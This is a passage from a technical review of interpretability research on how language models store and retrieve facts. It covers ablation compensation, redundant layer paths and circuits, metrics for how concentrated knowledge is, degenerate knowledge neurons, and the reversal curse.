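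Rushing and Nanda favour a different idea, iterative inference, though they present it as speculative. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final output, and many components reduce its remaining error. For example, a component might close half the gap between the current logit of "Italy" and a target of 6. If earlier layers bring the logit to 8, the component subtracts 1, and the result is 7. If an ablation in those layers lowers the logit from 8 to 4, the component adds 1, and the result is 5. The ablation removed 4 but lowered the final logit by only 2, because the component switched from lowering the logit to raising it.

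Ahmad and colleagues observed similar reversals. On true statements, a neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin by 1.42 in the intact model and raised it by 0.47 when the key neurons took their opposite values. Rushing and Nanda found that when they fed some heads' output back into those heads' input, the heads' direct effect shrank in proportion. They also found that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But other heads reinforced themselves when fed their own output, and previous-token and induction heads seem to have no substitutes, so iterative inference can describe only part of what a network does.

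A further explanation, from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), is that a network whose layers add to a running vector is like a large collection of paths. A signal can pass through each layer or around it, so n layers give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one layer leaves half of them intact. In the paper's image recognition experiments, deleting one layer from such a network usually did little harm, while deleting one from an ordinary network without these bypasses reduced its accuracy to chance.

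Having many paths explains robustness better than it explains compensation, because the surviving paths don't make up for a deletion if they carry only what they carried before. Deleting a component causes a smaller drop in performance than its direct effect only if its influence through later layers had opposed that effect. This happens both when a later component cancels part of its signal and when its signal suppresses a backup component.

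## Patching experiments: several sets of layers that recover the same fact

Patching can show how few layers have to process a subject before the model can give the right answer, whereas ablation removes something and measures the loss. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) investigated this minimum in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For most of the facts tested, at least two different sets of layers were each enough for the model to answer correctly.

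### Freezing and isolating the subject

The method changes only the vectors at the subject's tokens. It treats each layer, attention and MLP together, as one step in processing them. An operation called "lock" copies the subject's vectors from one layer into all higher layers, so later layers can't change them. If the model still gives the right answer, the subject needed no further processing.

A second operation, "isolate", tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough to recover the fact. The lowest chosen layer receives the subject's embedding, the vector with which the subject enters the network, and each later chosen layer receives the output of the previous chosen one. The layers in between receive activations from a prompt about another subject with a different answer, so any attention head that reads the subject's position in those layers gets activations for the wrong subject.

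In the paper's example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the other subject is Bill Gates. Locking shows that Merkel's vectors are good enough after layer 9. The search then finds the longest jump from the embedding that keeps the answer "German". With a jump to layer 5, the model answers "English", but a jump to layer 4 works. From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. The search continues until locking the latest output is enough to keep the answer, or until it reaches layer 9.

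The resulting path is minimal in that the search could not skip any of its layers, but another combination of layers might be shorter. To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without the upper limit set by locking.

### Main and alternative paths

They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with one-token answers that the model got right. The table gives averages, with layers numbered from 0 and the embedding counted as a step.

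| | Llama, main | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the path | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Steps | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The search found an alternative to the main path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginnings of main paths to the endings of alternative ones. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, so the steps of the two paths are partly interchangeable.

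The final state of a path is often not enough to recover the fact. When the researchers kept only the final state of a main path and replaced everything before it with another subject's activations, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. For alternative paths, both models failed on about 77%. In 50.1% of Llama's main paths and 80.6% of its alternative ones, attention had to carry information from at least one earlier step to later tokens. Part of the retrieval may therefore happen at the tokens after the subject, where the method leaves every layer free to run.

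### How much the paths prove

Most paths needed more than one layer, which is good evidence that recall takes several steps. But a layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. It may combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into one name, or convert the subject's vector into a form the next layer can use.

The evidence for skipping is weaker in Llama than in Qwen. Only 33.1% of Llama's main paths skipped a layer, compared with 78.6% of Qwen's. On average, Llama's main paths used 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to their end, so a typical one runs through the first few layers in order. The search also checks only whether the top answer stays the same, so a skipped layer may have contributed to the logit of "German" without being needed to keep it the top answer.

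The 80% figure for alternative paths could be too low or too high, depending on what it is taken to measure. The search is greedy and tries only two upper limits, so it can miss paths, and Hochman and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on redundancy. But two paths count as different even if they differ by only one layer, and the averages don't show how much the two paths for one fact overlap.

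The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. The search always takes the longest jump that works, which favours deep layers when there is no upper limit. In a second version, Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers the most recent state from the path instead of another subject's activations. The main paths hardly changed, but the average end of the alternative paths moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen. They suggest that the conflicting subject in the first version had forced the model to compute the attribute earlier.

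The experiments also don't show whether the model uses the deeper layers in this way when no one intervenes, or whether the alternative paths are remnants of training. Still, these paths may explain why the best layer to edit is often not the one that tracing identifies, since an edit may succeed at any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored.

### Routes and copies

When two paths are each sufficient to recover a fact, the model can reach it by two routes, but both routes may depend on the same weights. Because patching changes only activations, it does not show whether the model has a second copy of the fact, meaning a separate set of weights that would still encode it if the first were erased.

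The search could report a main path and an alternative path whether the network stored one copy of a fact or two. Suppose that only the MLP in layer 2 links Merkel to German. A path through layers 0, 2 and 4 and another through layers 0, 2, 9 and 12 would both use that copy, so erasing the link from layer 2 would break both. If layers 3 and 9 each contained the link instead, a path through layers 0, 3 and 4 would use one copy and a path through layers 0, 9 and 12 would use the other. Erasing the link from layer 3 would then break only the first path.

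Paths with no layer in common would be better evidence for two copies of the fact, but still not proof. All paths start from the same embedding and rely on the same later attention heads to carry the attribute to the end of the prompt. Some of these heads may store the link to the attribute themselves, as in GPT-2, so two separate paths might each only identify Merkel, with such a head supplying the attribute.

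A fact can be redundant without any component holding a whole copy of it. If ten components each add 1 to the logit of "German", and the model predicts "German" when they add at least 5 in total, any five of them are enough, which gives 252 sufficient sets of five.

A researcher could distinguish routes from copies by erasing the fact from the weights of the main path's layers and then running the alternative path in the altered model. The erasure would have to leave the model able to recognize the name, because otherwise both paths could fail even if a second copy existed. Hochman and colleagues changed no weights, so their results establish that the model has redundant routes to the fact, but not that it stores more than one copy.

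Patching can also make one source of a fact look like two. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words anywhere in a text using attention in both directions. They masked the subject and restored its activations in one block of layers. Restoring layers 0 to 8 recovered 94.6% of the lost probability, and restoring layers 18 to 25 recovered all of it, so either block seemed sufficient.

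They then restored one block while holding the other at its corrupted values. Restoring the late block still recovered everything, but restoring the early block recovered only 1.9%. The late layers pass on what the early layers have retrieved. Within the early block, retrieval was distributed across components. Restoring the attention in layer 0 alone recovered 23.8%, restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovered 78.1%, and restoring both recovered 94.3%.

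The isolate operation avoids this mistake because it starts from the embedding and fills the skipped layers with another subject's activations. Hochman and colleagues still found a similar division between computing information and passing it on. When they replaced the subject's vectors after the end of the main path, the model failed on more than 99% of prompts, although those layers had no further processing to do.

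### A common entry point

Several routes might also depend on one early step that identifies the subject. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one subject, whatever the prompt asks about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 popular subjects. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, but left the score for Donald Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

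Activating a neuron could also restore facts. Yona and colleagues replaced the subject's name with "X", gave X the average vector of many subjects, and then activated one subject's neuron. A correct answer appeared among the model's top five tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron.

These neurons give access to a subject rather than a single fact, and some respond to related subjects, such as Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. The evidence that they are necessary is also weaker than it looks, because a negative multiplier reverses a signal instead of removing it. The effects were less consistent in other model families. But if one neuron controls access to facts about Obama, all paths for those facts should include its layer, even if they differ in other layers. The layer-by-layer search could test this.

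Hochman and colleagues found little sign of an explicit identification step. They inserted states from each path into another prompt to see whether the model could produce the subject's full name. It could do so from at least one state on only 12.9% of main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. A neuron might still encode the subject's identity in a form this test doesn't detect.

Results from models that also process images suggest that deeper layers do not always take over when early ones fail. According to *Too Late to Recall* (2025), the language models underlying three LLaVA systems recall facts with early MLPs at the subject's tokens. When the subject came as an image, the LLaVA systems could not use those MLPs properly, and their factual recall was worse.

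### Different circuits for the same task

Researchers have found even more variety in circuits, which are sets of connections between components that are enough to perform a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve the Mary-and-John task, penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96. Each answered every test prompt correctly with all other connections set to zero.

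Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike the backups in the Hydra effect. Their explanation, which resembles the ten-component example, is that the output is approximately a sum of many contributions, and different subsets can add up to nearly the same result.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the circuits are not independent. Removing one of the two from the full network left about 31,000 connections, including 93% of the other circuit, but accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing. Either the few shared connections are crucial, or the connections left in the network interfere. Although 20 circuits for the task had very little in common, a core of 11 connections reached over 90% accuracy by itself.

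Three of those connections were enough for 86.7%. They lead from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7, which normally suppresses names the model is about to predict. In the stripped-down circuit, this head receives nothing to direct its attention, so it attends equally to all positions. It probably solves the task by lowering the score of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once. If so, a circuit can be sufficient in isolation without working the way the intact model does.

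Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits compute different things. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using tokens of varying frequency. The circuits differed in structure, but their connections also worked for tokens of other frequencies. A core shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a control, the researchers trained small networks that used separate components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

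How much two circuits appear to differ also depends on whether components or connections are compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared whole components in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models and found that circuits for individual examples of a task used mostly the same components. Two circuits can thus use the same MLPs but differ in almost all the connections between them. None of these studies tested for copies of a stored fact, but they show why a different set of connections is weak evidence of a second copy.

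### Parallel pathways in a larger model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found several pathways on almost every prompt they examined in Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced how these influenced one another. When the prompt asked about Michael Jordan's sport, one pathway led from features for Jordan to "basketball", and another led from the word "sport" to sports in general. The two pathways combine to give the answer, so this is additive recall rather than redundancy.

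The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is closer to a case of two routes. One pathway led to "Austin" through features for Texas, and another led there directly from Dallas. But when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The direct pathway contributed to the right answer but was too weak to preserve it.

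Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. When several layers repeat a step, it also tends to merge the repeats into a single feature, so it could hide duplicate storage.

On a similar question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues traced 257 important neurons and sorted 23 of them into six groups by meaning. Suppressing the two neurons in the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers could multiply activations by anything from −4 to 4, so this result shows that two neurons can override the other routes to "Austin". It does not show that those routes would fail if the two neurons' activations were set to zero.

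## Measures of how widely a fact is spread

The 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues traced and the 11 connections at the core of the Mary-and-John circuits come from different procedures, so they aren't comparable as measures of spread. Researchers can measure spread in four main ways. They can measure how concentrated the attribution scores are, find the smallest set of units whose removal destroys the fact, find the smallest set that is enough to produce it, or compare the damage from removing several units at once to the summed damage from removing them one at a time.

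Two invented networks show how these measures can give different results. In both, units a, b, c and d each add 1.5 to the logit of "Italy", for a total of 6, while "Greece" has a fixed logit of 5. In the additive network, the units don't affect each other. In the paired network, a is paired with b and c with d, and if one member of a pair is lost, the other doubles its output to 3.

| Measure | Additive network | Paired network |
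|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |
| Loss from removing any one unit | 1.5 | 0 |
| Smallest set whose removal destroys the fact | 1 unit | 2 units (a and b, or c and d) |
| Smallest set that is enough for the fact | 4 units | 2 units (one from each pair) |
| Loss from removing a and b together | 3 | 3 |
| Loss from removing a and c together | 3 | 0 |

Showing that the units in the paired network matter, and which of them are partners, requires removing them two at a time, because removing one at a time suggests that none of them matter.

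### Concentration of attribution scores

Suppose that each of n units has a score sᵢ of zero or more, such as the size of its direct effect, and that pᵢ is its share of the total. Three common summaries are

participation ratio = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

normalized entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Gini coefficient = Σ (2i − n − 1) sᵢ / (n Σ sᵢ), with the scores in ascending order

The participation ratio is an effective number of units. It equals 1 if one unit has the whole score and n if all n units have equal scores. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses it to estimate the effective number of candidates for the next token. Normalized entropy ranges from 0 when one unit has the whole score to 1 when all scores are equal, which lets *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compare models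 with different numbers of layers. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when a few units dominate. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses it as one measure of how a feature's effects are distributed over the vocabulary.

If four units have scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 3, the normalized entropy is 0.90 and the Gini coefficient is 0.25. Adding 96 units that score zero leaves the participation ratio at 3, but lowers the normalized entropy to 0.27 and raises the Gini coefficient to 0.97. By those two measures, the fact goes from widely spread to highly concentrated because the researcher counted more units.

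Negative contributions cause a different problem, because they cancel positive ones. If one keeps the signs, contributions of 4, 4 and −2 give a participation ratio of exactly 1, the same as if only one unit contributed. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) avoids this cancellation by squaring each contribution before computing the entropy. But squaring gives large contributions more weight, which lowers the participation ratio of 3, 1, 1 and 1 from 3 to 1.7.

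The treatment of extreme values can matter just as much. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested the entropy of neuron activations as a detector of what a model knows. At one layer, changing the cap on extreme activations raised the detector's AUC from 0.509, no better than guessing, to 0.782.

None of these formulas can distinguish the two invented networks, because their attribution scores are identical. Shapley values, which average a unit's contribution over every order in which the units could be added, don't help because they also give each unit 1.5 in both networks. Using the losses from single ablations as scores is worse, because in the paired network all four losses are zero and the participation ratio is undefined. Measurement noise of 0.02 on one unit and 0.01 on another would then produce a ratio of 1.8, and the fact would look compact.

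A concentrated score may also have little to do with storage. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed a way to find "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons with high attribution scores for a fact. Their method raises each neuron from a baseline to its actual activation in small steps and adds up how strongly the right answer's probability responds. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied this method to a layer of 3,072 neurons, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Berlin", "Jupiter" and "Au". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points. These neurons promoted function words, so they had a large effect on the answer without storing it.

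### Smallest sets

Removing a set of units destroys a fact if the model then loses the answer. A set is sufficient if the model keeps the answer when all other units are removed. When no unit opposes the answer, removing a set destroys the fact exactly when the set includes at least one member of every sufficient set. In the paired network, the smallest sufficient sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Only {a, b} and {c, d} share a unit with all four, so they are the only pairs whose removal destroys the fact.

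Neither size is informative alone. Removing one unit is enough to destroy the fact both in the additive network and in a network where a single unit adds all 6. The two networks differ in their smallest sufficient set, which has four units in the first and one in the second. Both sizes also depend on the competing answer. If the logit of "Greece" were 4 instead of 5, removing any one unit from the additive network would not destroy the fact, and any three units would suffice.

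An exact search may have to test all 2ⁿ subsets of n components. Researchers therefore narrow down the candidates first or search greedily, as in the minimal-path experiments, and report the smallest set they found, which may not be the smallest possible.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested every subset of a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the group by linking neurons that were repeatedly important on the same prompts. These neurons, each in a different layer, make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". This is grammar rather than a fact, but the group is a counterpart in a real model to the invented networks. The researchers zeroed nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers at the last position and measured how far the next-token probabilities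 moved from the intact model's, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Four, without those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Three, without those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Two neurons work almost as well as six, yet no single neuron is necessary. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour has three neurons at the researchers' usual necessity threshold of 0.7, but would have two at a threshold of 0.6. Other groups are much less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

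### Joint against separate removal

If L(S) is the fall in the correct logit after removing a set S, the gap between joint and separate removal is

gap(S) = L(S) − Σ L({i}), summed over the units i in S

In the additive network, the gap is always 0. In the paired network, it is 3 for a and b, and 0 for a and c. A positive gap means that each unit compensates for the loss of the other, and conditional co-ablation uses the same kind of comparison to search for backups. A negative gap can mean that the units work only together. If a and b produced 6 logits only when both were active, removing either or both would lower the output by 6 logits, so the gap would be −6.

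The choice of scale can create a gap between the sum of the separate losses and the joint loss even when the units don't interact. If "Italy" and "Greece" are the only candidates in the additive network, "Italy" has a probability of 73%. Removing any one unit lowers this to 38%, and removing all four lowers it to 1%. The four separate losses therefore add up to 141 percentage points, while the joint loss is only 72.

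This makes ratios below 1 hard to interpret. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Ablating pairs of features jointly did 0.74 times as much damage as the separate ablations, and for triples the ratio was 0.59. The paper attributes this to redundancy, but units that can replace each other should push the ratio above 1. A ratio below 1 fits better with features that act on the same targets, that depend on each other, or whose measured effect has a ceiling.

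### Degenerate knowledge neurons

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for separate groups of neurons that can each supply the same fact. In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job and also have jobs of their own. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* with two groups that both store the dominant variant of COVID-19. One group also stores the capital of China, and the other stores the capital of the United States.

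Their definition compares the probability P of the right answer when different groups are active:

P(all groups) ≈ P(any one group) ≫ P(no group)

To find such groups, they start from a fact's knowledge neurons and define the distance between two neurons in adjacent layers as 1/|w|, where w is the weight connecting them. For neurons further apart, they add up the distances along the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. They then raise a distance threshold from zero, which merges neurons into clusters, and keep the clusters that last over a wide range of thresholds. They discard any cluster that can't by itself give the right answer a probability of at least 0.3.

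In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by less than 20% of its original value as long as one group remained. Suppressing them all lowered it by roughly 40% to 60%. The small drops are partly a result of the selection, since its last step keeps only clusters that work alone. The larger drop when all were suppressed is better evidence that the groups can substitute for each other. But around half of the probability still remained, so something outside these groups also supported the answer.

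Neither the definition nor the search requires a group to serve other facts as well, though this is supposed to distinguish degeneracy from plain redundancy. The distance measure also ignores the sign of a weight, as Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge, so a neuron that strongly inhibits another counts as close to it.

### Are common facts more widely spread?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared 12 relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. For each relation, they ranked MLP neurons by how well their activations distinguished prompts about it from other prompts. They then zeroed the top neurons and tested the model on 50 new subjects. In the smaller model, zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after they zeroed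 50,000 neurons. They suggest that relations with fewer possible answers may depend on fewer neurons.

They also examined 103 facts that survived the loss of the top 1,000 neurons but not of the top 3,000. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000, the model still answered 78 correctly, so most of these facts could survive the loss of either group but not of both. One would expect this pattern from backups, but it would also occur if both groups added to the answer's logit and the model could still give the answer after losing either contribution.

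Facts that the models still recalled after losing 3,000 neurons tended to appear in more documents of Dolma, an open text collection used in place of Llama-2's undisclosed training data. The difference was statistically significant in the larger model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11). *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) found a similar pattern after an edit that targeted weight components with little influence on the training loss. Relations ranked as more frequent, such as a country's largest city, were less affected, although the ranking used only a proxy for frequency.

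Common facts may be more robust without being more widely spread. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro, encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble recalling them. If the correct answer for a rare fact scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, slight damage is enough to change the model's answer, however many units contribute to it. Comparing common and rare facts with equal score gaps would separate this explanation from wider spread.

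Model size had no consistent effect across the relations that Liu, Chen and colleagues tested. They used the same number of neurons in both models, which was 0.36% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model and 0.23% in the larger.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

The six neurons that handle "an" are 0.007% of the MLP neurons in their layers, but they occupy six of the model's 32 layers, so the behaviour is much less compact by layer count than by neuron count. Neuron counts may not be comparable with each other, because neurons can be defined differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues count the columns of three matrices in each MLP, which gives 835,584 neurons for the smaller Llama-2, while the more usual count of hidden units gives 352,256.

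The value used to replace a unit's output can also change the result. In the additive network, zeroing one unit destroys the fact. If each unit's average output over all country prompts were 0.9, mean ablation would remove only 0.6 per unit, and two units would have to be ablated to bring "Italy" below "Greece". Substituting outputs from a prompt about a Greek landmark could reverse the signal, as in the dose experiments.

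A method can find different neurons for different phrasings of a question. If it finds 20 neurons for each of two phrasings and 8 are the same, the fact involves 8 neurons by the overlap or 32 by the union. The overlap may leave out a backup that only one phrasing uses, while the union may include neurons that only process the wording. Even the neurons for "an" were unnecessary in common expressions such as "to give you an example".

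Deleting parameters may also leave a model able to use a fact to answer one kind of question but not another. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) deleted a random quarter of the parameters in the expert modules that small models used as a memory. Accuracy on single facts remained at 0.997, but accuracy on new questions that combined two facts fell from 0.807 to 0.524.

Allowing more units makes more behaviour look localized. On 6.7% of prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 16 neurons that accounted for at least one layer's contribution. With up to 128 neurons, the figure was 10.3%, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Retrieval and computation made up only 2.9% of the prompts covered by the groups they classified. This low share doesn't show that facts are more spread out than grammar, because they examined only the last position and would miss neurons that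 add information to the subject's vector.

### Learned features can hide spread

A fact that involves many neurons may involve few learned features. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for studying facts through sparse autoencoder features, partly because individual neurons may each contribute very little. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream receives only the running total of what the layers have added. If five layers each add a fifth of the vector for "Italy", the autoencoder may represent the sum with one feature. Removing that feature removes what all five layers added, so the effect of removing it doesn't show that the weights behind the fact are in one place.

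To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues replaced its MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compares these transcoders with a version that has separate features for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate features formed a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues consider the shorter result easier to interpret, but warn that the transcoder's causal structure differs from the model's.

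The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the joint length is √16 = 4, so its penalty can be much smaller than the total for 16 features that each write to one layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed the effect in a small network built to compute an answer in two steps. The transcoder reproduced the output perfectly without using any features in the second layer, although removing that layer's neuron from the real network broke the computation. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the attribution in cross-layer circuits came from features in the first two layers, whereas with a separate transcoder for each layer it was spread fairly evenly over the layers.

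Learned features can also make something concentrated in a few layers look widely spread. *fmxcoders* examined crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers at once. The features' output weights were spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers drove each feature's activation.

### What a claim needs to specify

A claim that a fact is localized or distributed can be checked only if researchers state which of the three meanings of "localized" they use and which model, prompts and paraphrases the claim covers. They also have to specify the units, the total number of units, the replacement value, the token positions and the parts of the network left running. The results should include changes in both logits and answers, for sets of units of several sizes and for random sets of the same sizes. Joint ablations are needed to support a claim that no unit matters,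 and a claim based on learned features needs to be tested in the original network.

The claim "Six neurons handle the word after 'an'" omits most of the details needed to check it. A checkable version would be that, in Llama-3.1-8B, with all but four of the other MLP neurons in the group's six layers already zeroed, zeroing the group's neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 at the last position raises the mean KL divergence from 0.06 to 2.20. It would also specify that this mean is over 100 prompts that had passed the tests for the whole group.

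## Whether "A is B" and "B is A" are stored as separate entries

Most of the experiments described so far name the subject and test for the attribute. Someone who knows that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can usually also say who Pfeiffer's son is, and would consider this one piece of knowledge. A language model may answer one question and fail the other, which suggests that its weights hold two entries where a person seems to need one. If so, editing one entry will leave the other unchanged.

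### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with invented celebrities, so the models could not have read about them before. GPT-3 was fine-tuned on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order. Given new prompts containing the description, the largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but 0.0% of the time if they had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra facts shown in both orders did not help.

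The effect was milder for real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it named the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know how often each order had appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A" when the prompt itself contained "A is B".

Later work mostly attributed reversal failures to the order of words in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the effect of word order from that of understanding inverse relations and concluded that only word order was responsible. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task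 where Llama scored 0%.

### Why next-token training teaches one direction

A model that trains on the sentence "A is B" minimises the loss

−log P(A) − log P(is | A) − log P(B | A is)

The first term makes A more likely at the start of a text, before B appears. The last term rewards the model for predicting B after A. No term rewards it for predicting A after B. Berglund and colleagues call the resulting update "myopic" because it may add information about B to what the network computes for A, but nothing trains the network to add information about A to what it computes for B.

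The linear associative memory described earlier shows the same asymmetry. If the matrix stores the fact as v_B k_Aᵀ, multiplying it by the key for B gives v_B (k_A · k_B), which is close to zero and points towards B rather than A. To answer the reverse question, the matrix needs a second term, v_A k_Bᵀ. In a sense the first term already contains the reverse pairing, because its transpose would turn v_B back into k_A, but a transformer never multiplies by the transpose when it runs. Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, as described in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026). In that model, training drives the probability of the forward answer towards one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

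Changing the training data can get around the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, the second time in reverse order but with names left intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a new data recipe to raise the success rate of a left-to-right model with 1 billion parameters from near zero to 50% (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*). But we can't tell from a correct reverse answer whether the model has merged the two directions or learned a second entry.

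### Masked training and the evidence for two entries

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for the difference inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. They used two kinds of training. A masked language model fills in hidden tokens in a sentence using the words on both sides. A masked decoder is an ordinary left-to-right model that sees a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the full sentence, and learns to predict the full version. The training data included many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that relations are reversible, but included the test facts only in the forward direction.

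| Dataset | Masked language model | Masked decoder | Either model, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Plain next-token training scored close to 0%. In the lower two rows, the two middle columns compare BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, with a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, so they don't isolate the effect of the objective.

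The last column shows that the reverse answers come from training examples that hide A in "A is B", so that the model must predict A from only the relation and B. Without those examples, it never gives a correct reverse answer. Even then, the masked decoder had to predict A as part of the full sentence, but it could copy A from the version with gaps. The model therefore has to predict A without seeing it to learn the reverse direction. Likewise, it has to predict B without seeing it to learn the forward direction. A masked language model that had seen B in every training example, but never had to predict it, scored 0% when asked for B.

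Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations inside the MLPs at the position of the answer. If the two directions shared an entry, a fact and its reverse should produce more similar activations than two unrelated facts. In both kinds of model, the activations for the reverse remained far from those for the forward fact. The researchers also subtracted the reverse activations from the forward ones and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between two separate facts. In the masked decoder, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked language model, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts that shared the same A. The researchers found no common "reverse this fact" direction and concluded that the models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries.

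The training results support this conclusion better than the activations do. The distances are averages over 20 facts, the models are small, and a linear classifier would miss a non-linear mapping between the two directions, as the paper acknowledges. The two analyses also give different results for which model groups facts by A more strongly. The activations after "A is" must lead to B and those after "B is" must lead to A, so they would differ somewhat even if they relied on some of the same weights. Removing the practice at predicting A is a cleaner test, and it shows that the model has to learn each direction separately, but not that it stores them in different weights.

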